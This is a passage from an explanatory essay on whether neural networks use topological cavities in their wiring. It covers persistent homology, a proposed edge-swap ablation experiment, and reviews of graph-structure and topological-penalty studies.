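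The timing of the cells' firing is enough to produce this torus, so it would exist even if no other neuron used their signals. A test of whether it is used would have to shift the activity partway around one of the torus's loops and check whether the animal behaves as though it were somewhere else. A shift of half a loop should make the animal behave as though it were displaced by half the grid's spacing, and a shift of a full loop should have no effect.

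Conversely, a circuit can depend on a ring of connections and have no cavity in its wiring. If eight units form a ring and each connects to its two neighbours, then β1 = 8 − 8 + 1 = 1, ignoring the direction of the connections. A working ring attractor also needs inhibition, which a ninth unit connected to all eight can supply. With that unit, the network has 9 units, 16 connections and 8 filled triangles, which together fill the ring. Its Euler characteristic is 9 − 16 + 8 = 1, and since it has one connected piece and no hollow void, β1 is 0.

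The inhibitory unit fills the cavity, but it also keeps the activity in a single bump. Removing it would restore the cavity but ruin the compass, because activity could spread around the whole ring. Someone who looked for function by counting cavities in the wiring would therefore rate the broken circuit above the working one.

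## How could one test whether a cavity in the wiring is used?

Counting cavities is a poor way to look for function, but a particular cavity could still matter in a particular network. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the cavity, which is much harder than intervening on an attention head or a neuron.

### Why a cavity is hard to ablate

As the first section showed, a cavity has no definite list of members, because different loops can enclose it. Ablating "the boundary" therefore means choosing one of many boundaries, and the number of choices grows quickly. Suppose that each of the four connections around the hole in the four-unit network also has a detour through its own extra unit, and that the triangle formed by the connection and its detour is filled. A loop can take either the connection or the detour at each of the four places, which gives 2⁴ = 16 loops around one hole.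 Sizemore and colleagues point out that there may be several shortest loops, and that the best choice of loop may differ between when a cavity appears and just before it fills.

Ablating a boundary also removes units, connections and strength. Suppose the units in the four-unit network just add up their weighted inputs, and the connections have their earlier strengths of 0.9 for A→B, 0.8 for B→D, 0.7 for A→C and 0.6 for C→D. A then affects D with a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through B and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 through C, or 1.14 in total.

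| Change to the network | Effect of A on D | Cavities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ablate C | 0.72 | 0 |
| Add A→D with a strength of 0.01 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Change C→D from 0.6 to −0.6 | 0.30 | 1 |

Ablating B, ablating C and adding the weak connection all remove the cavity, but they change the output by 63%, 37% and less than 1%, respectively. Flipping the sign of C→D changes the output by 74% but leaves the cavity unchanged, because the flag complex ignores signs. In this network, the routes and their weights fully explain the changes in output.

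The architecture and parameters of any artificial network together determine what it does, so a cavity in its wiring can't be an extra cause. The claim that a network uses a cavity has to mean something weaker, such as that changes which open or close the cavity affect behaviour more than otherwise similar changes do.

### Why only long-lived cavities are candidates

The weak A→D connection reduces the number of cavities from one to zero but barely changes the persistent homology. The cavity still appears at a threshold of 0.6 and now fills at 0.01 instead of staying open down to zero, so its lifetime falls from 0.6 to 0.59.

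The stability theorem of persistent homology guarantees this kind of behaviour. If no connection's strength changes by more than ε, we can pair the cavities before the change with those after it so that the births and deaths in each pair differ by at most ε. Any cavity without a partner has a lifetime of at most 2ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, a cavity that lasts from 0.6 to 0.3 must survive, because its birth stays at 0.5 or above and its death at 0.4 or below.

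A short-lived cavity, unlike a long-lived one, can be removed by small changes to connection strengths. If a cavity appears when the strength threshold is lowered to 0.60 and fills at 0.58, we can set every connection strength from 0.58 to 0.60 to 0.59. The cavity then fills as soon as it appears, and no connection has changed by more than 0.01. If the network behaves as before, it didn't need the cavity. If its behaviour changes, the loss of the cavity may not be the cause, because small changes to thousands of connections can add up.

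This is a reason to test only long-lived cavities, but a long lifetime isn't evidence that the network uses the cavity. The cavity in the table has the same lifetime before and after the sign flip that ruins the output. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, similarly warns that stability doesn't by itself show that a topological summary measures how well a network generalises. Lifetimes also depend on the scale of the hidden units, so a researcher should put the units on a common scale before measuring lifetimes, as the section on trained weights described.

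### A proposed experiment with edge swaps

The design described here is a proposal. No published study found so far has isolated a wiring cavity in a trained artificial network, though such a study may exist. In the closest experiment on a brain model, Egas Santander and colleagues rewired a simulated cortex, but they changed simplices and reciprocal connections and did not target cavities.

It uses the swap that Milo's team used to randomise networks, which replaces the connections A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B. If A and C are in the same layer, and B and D are too, the swap preserves the number of connections between each pair of layers and at each unit. If the two connections have equal weights, it also preserves each unit's total incoming and outgoing weight.

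The experimenter makes many such swaps in a trained network, one at a time and without retraining. They then check whether the swaps that close a long-lived cavity do more damage than matched swaps that leave the cavities intact.

The network needs skip connections because without them there are no triangles to fill a loop. A swap could then change the number of cavities at a given threshold only by changing the number of connected pieces. The network should also be sparse, so that there are unconnected places where a swap can add a connection.

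One could make a matched pair of swaps in a larger network that contains the four-unit network. In the larger network, unit F is in the same layer as A, and unit E is in the same layer as D. A connects to E both directly and through a unit G, which makes a feedforward loop. The first swap replaces A→E and F→D with A→D and F→E. This breaks the loop through G, creates two feedforward loops (through B and through C) and closes the cavity. The control is the same swap in another part of the network, where the wiring is identical except for an additional connection B→C that already fills the cavity.

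| Location | Feedforward loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|
| Without B→C | 1 before, 2 after | 1 before, 0 after |
| With B→C | 3 before, 4 after | 0 before, 0 after |

Both swaps add a shortcut from A to D and raise the number of feedforward loops by one, but only one swap closes a cavity.

The two swaps should also match in the layers they affect, the amount of weight they move and the damage one would predict from the individual connections. For the prediction, let g be the rate at which the network's error, or loss, rises as a connection's weight increases. One can calculate g for a missing connection too, by treating its weight as zero. If both original connections have weight w, the predicted change in loss is

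ΔL ≈ w × (g_AD − g_AE + g_FE − g_FD).

After training, g is usually close to zero for existing connections. If w is 0.5 and g is 0.06 for A→D, 0.02 for F→E, and zero for the other two, the predicted change in loss is 0.5 × (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.04. The control should also have a predicted change of about 0.04. If the loss rises by 0.07 when the cavity closes and by 0.05 in the control, the extra 0.02 is damage that the four separate changes don't predict.

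This matching could hide a real effect if closing a cavity does damage mainly through the individual connections, so it would be sensible to report the comparison with and without the matching. The prediction is also a first-order approximation, which becomes less accurate as w increases.

There should be enough pairs to swap. A thousand connections between the same two layers give 499,500 possible pairs, though many swaps would create a connection that already exists. The software can also narrow the search. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) explains that one can trace each cavity's birth and death to the particular simplices that create and fill it.

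### What the result could and couldn't show

The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose control swaps raise the loss by 0.05 on average, and the experimenter decides to ignore differences smaller than 0.01. If the 95% confidence interval for the extra damage runs from −0.003 to 0.004, the result is evidence against the cavity being used. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.03, the experiment was too small to tell.

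The result should also hold at more than one threshold. An effect that appears at only one would be evidence against the network using the cavity. In the example, the new A→D connection has strength 0.5, so it cuts the cavity's lifetime from 0.6 to 0.1 but leaves the cavity open at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. If the network uses the cavity, swaps that remove more of its lifetime should do more extra damage. If swaps that open cavities do as much extra damage as swaps that close them, the network is probably sensitive to unfamiliar wiring and doesn't depend on the cavities it had.

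Each trained network counts as one independent observation, however many swaps it undergoes. Gogulapati's study compared networks trained under different conditions from five sets of starting weights. In two comparisons, all five differences went the same way. But five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, so the test could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625. With six networks, the minimum is about 0.03. Testing seven thresholds with the usual correction for multiple comparisons would require at least nine networks.

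A positive result would still be ambiguous. The new A→D connection completes an all-to-all group of four units in the control location, but not where the cavity closes. If the two swaps do different amounts of damage, the cause could be that group rather than the closing of the cavity.

A better choice of swaps can't remove this problem entirely, because the Euler characteristic ties the Betti numbers to the numbers of simplices. If the numbers of units, connections, triangles and connected pieces stay the same, β1 can change only if something else does, such as the number of all-to-all groups of four or the number of hollow voids. Because a cavity can't change by itself, the experiment is better at ruling out a role for a cavity than at showing that a network uses one. To make a convincing positive case, one would also need to describe the mechanism, including which signals the gap keeps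 apart, and make a correct prediction about a new input.

### Changing the wiring before training

Many more experiments alter a network's structure before or during training. They test whether the structure helps the network learn, not whether the trained network uses it. A network that starts without a cavity may learn another solution, so equal accuracy wouldn't show that the cavity is unused in a normally trained network. A structure could also make training easier but contribute nothing to the finished network's answers.

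The best-known of these experiments is in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* by You, Leskovec and colleagues (2020). They divided each hidden layer into 64 groups of units and drew a graph of the groups. Each group could always send signals to the corresponding group in the next layer, but it could send them to a different group there only if the graph joined the two. A complete graph gives an ordinary fully connected network. They tried 3,942 graphs in a five-layer network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and trained each version five times.

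The complete graph had an error rate of 33.34%, and the best graph had 32.05%. Picking the best of 3,942 graphs exaggerates the gain. If single runs vary by about 0.3 percentage points, the best of that many equally good graphs would look roughly 0.5 points better than average by luck. That is too little to explain the 1.29-point difference, and a whole region of graphs did well. These graphs had moderate clustering (the share of a group's neighbours that are also joined to each other) and short but not minimal paths between groups.

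It is less clear which property helped. You et al. kept the amount of computation within 0.5% of the baseline by changing the width of the layers, so networks with sparser graphs also had more units. Clustering and path length both depend on how many connections a graph has, and the average number of connections per group showed a similar relation to accuracy. The benefit also depended on depth. Graphs that did better in the five-layer network tended to do worse in the three-layer one, and with 11 layers no region of graphs was clearly better.

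Jiaxuan You and colleagues didn't count cavities. Even if they had, the count wouldn't have applied to the network's wiring, because a loop in their graph isn't a loop in the wiring. Each group of neurons appears once in every layer, so a triangle of three groups becomes a set of connections between successive layers, which contains no triangle.

*Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (Arya and Lee, 2025) extended this approach to communities, which are sets of nodes with more connections inside than outside. Arya and Lee divided 128 nodes into up to eight communities and varied μ, the share of each node's connections that led outside its own community. With five layers, every configuration in their main experiments beat the fully connected network, by up to 5.3%. With eight layers, every configuration with communities that they tested did worse.

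This is weak evidence that communities help. Arya and Lee kept the layers the same width, so their sparse networks had fewer weights than the baseline, which can reduce overfitting by itself. Comparing networks with different values of μ avoids this problem, because the expected number of connections stays the same. But that comparison favours weaker communities. They measured how distinct the communities were by the modularity,

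Q ≈ (1 − μ) − 1/c,

where c is the number of communities. With eight communities, Q reaches zero when μ is 7/8, which is what random mixing would give. Error kept falling as μ rose, so the best networks were those whose communities had almost or completely disappeared.

The reversal at eight layers may also be due to the extra layers, since deep networks without skip connections are often harder to train. Arya and Lee mention this difficulty as a possible factor. The baseline for that comparison has an error of 33.28%, the same as the fully connected network with five layers. If it is the same network, the eight-layer networks were compared with a shallower one. Arya and Lee also say their result reproduces a failure that You and colleagues found at eight layers, but that failure involved convolutional networks, a different architecture.

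One could adapt these experiments to cavities by training networks from pairs of starting graphs that match in connections per unit, clustering and path length but differ in their number of cavities. The Euler characteristic would limit this comparison in the same way it limits the swaps.

### Training with a topological penalty

Another approach is to let training change the topology. Training normally minimises a loss L, and a topological penalty changes this to

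L + λ × T,

where T measures some topological property and λ sets how much it matters. Researchers have used such penalties for years, but mostly on objects other than the wiring.

*A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) applies a penalty to the boundary a classifier draws between classes. The penalty discourages the classifier from drawing separate islands around a few unusual training examples, which is probably overfitting. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) still uses this method as its example of how to limit a model's complexity. According to *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization* (2020), most practical examples of topological penalties involve connected pieces, not loops or voids. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021)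 penalises the path the weights take during training, using a window of recent steps such as the last 50.

*Decorrelating neurons using persistence* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes a penalty that comes closer to the network's internal structure, but it acts on the co-activity graph. For each batch of training data, the method correlates the activity of pairs of units and finds the spanning tree with the strongest correlations. The penalty weakens only the correlations in this tree. Suppose three units have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The tree contains the 0.9 and the 0.8, so the penalty is −((1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.8)) = −0.3. If training reduces the 0.9 to 0.5, the tree contains the 0.8 and the 0.5, and the penalty falls to −0.7.

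Ballester and colleagues report higher accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 than with several common penalties. Reducing every correlation worked less well, which suggests that some redundancy is useful. But a spanning tree has no loops, so the experiment provides no evidence about cavities, even in the co-activity graph.

Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues applied a persistence penalty directly to a model's weights, and they describe it as the first such penalty. They tested it on linear regression with 100 features, where it pushed the weights toward forming clusters or having fewer peaks. They don't claim it works better than other penalties. Linear regression also has no hidden units whose wiring could enclose a cavity.

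Two recent studies examine the topology of the weights during training, but they treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its weights. Gogulapati notes that a loop in such a cloud of points isn't a loop of connections. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025), one network started with its units spread over a sphere, which is a single connected piece enclosing one void. The theory and experiments suggest that training with small steps preserves the topology, while large steps can change it substantially. These results don't show whether the topology affects what the network learns.

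Gogulapati trained 15 networks on images of clothes, with correct labels, random labels or random labels that changed after every pass through the data. The topology of the cloud early in training correctly predicted which kind of labels a network had received 60.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Predictions from ordinary measurements, such as the loss and the size of the weights, were right 66.7% of the time, and predictions from both together 60.0%. With so few networks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that topology added anything. The experiment changed the labels, not the topology, so it couldn't show what the loops do.

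One could penalize wiring cavities during training by strengthening the connections that fill them. The penalty would also change the weights, so any change in accuracy might not be due to the cavities. A suitable control would strengthen, by the same amount, equally strong connections in the same layers that don't fill a cavity. Edge swaps in the trained networks could then test whether the remaining cavities still matter.
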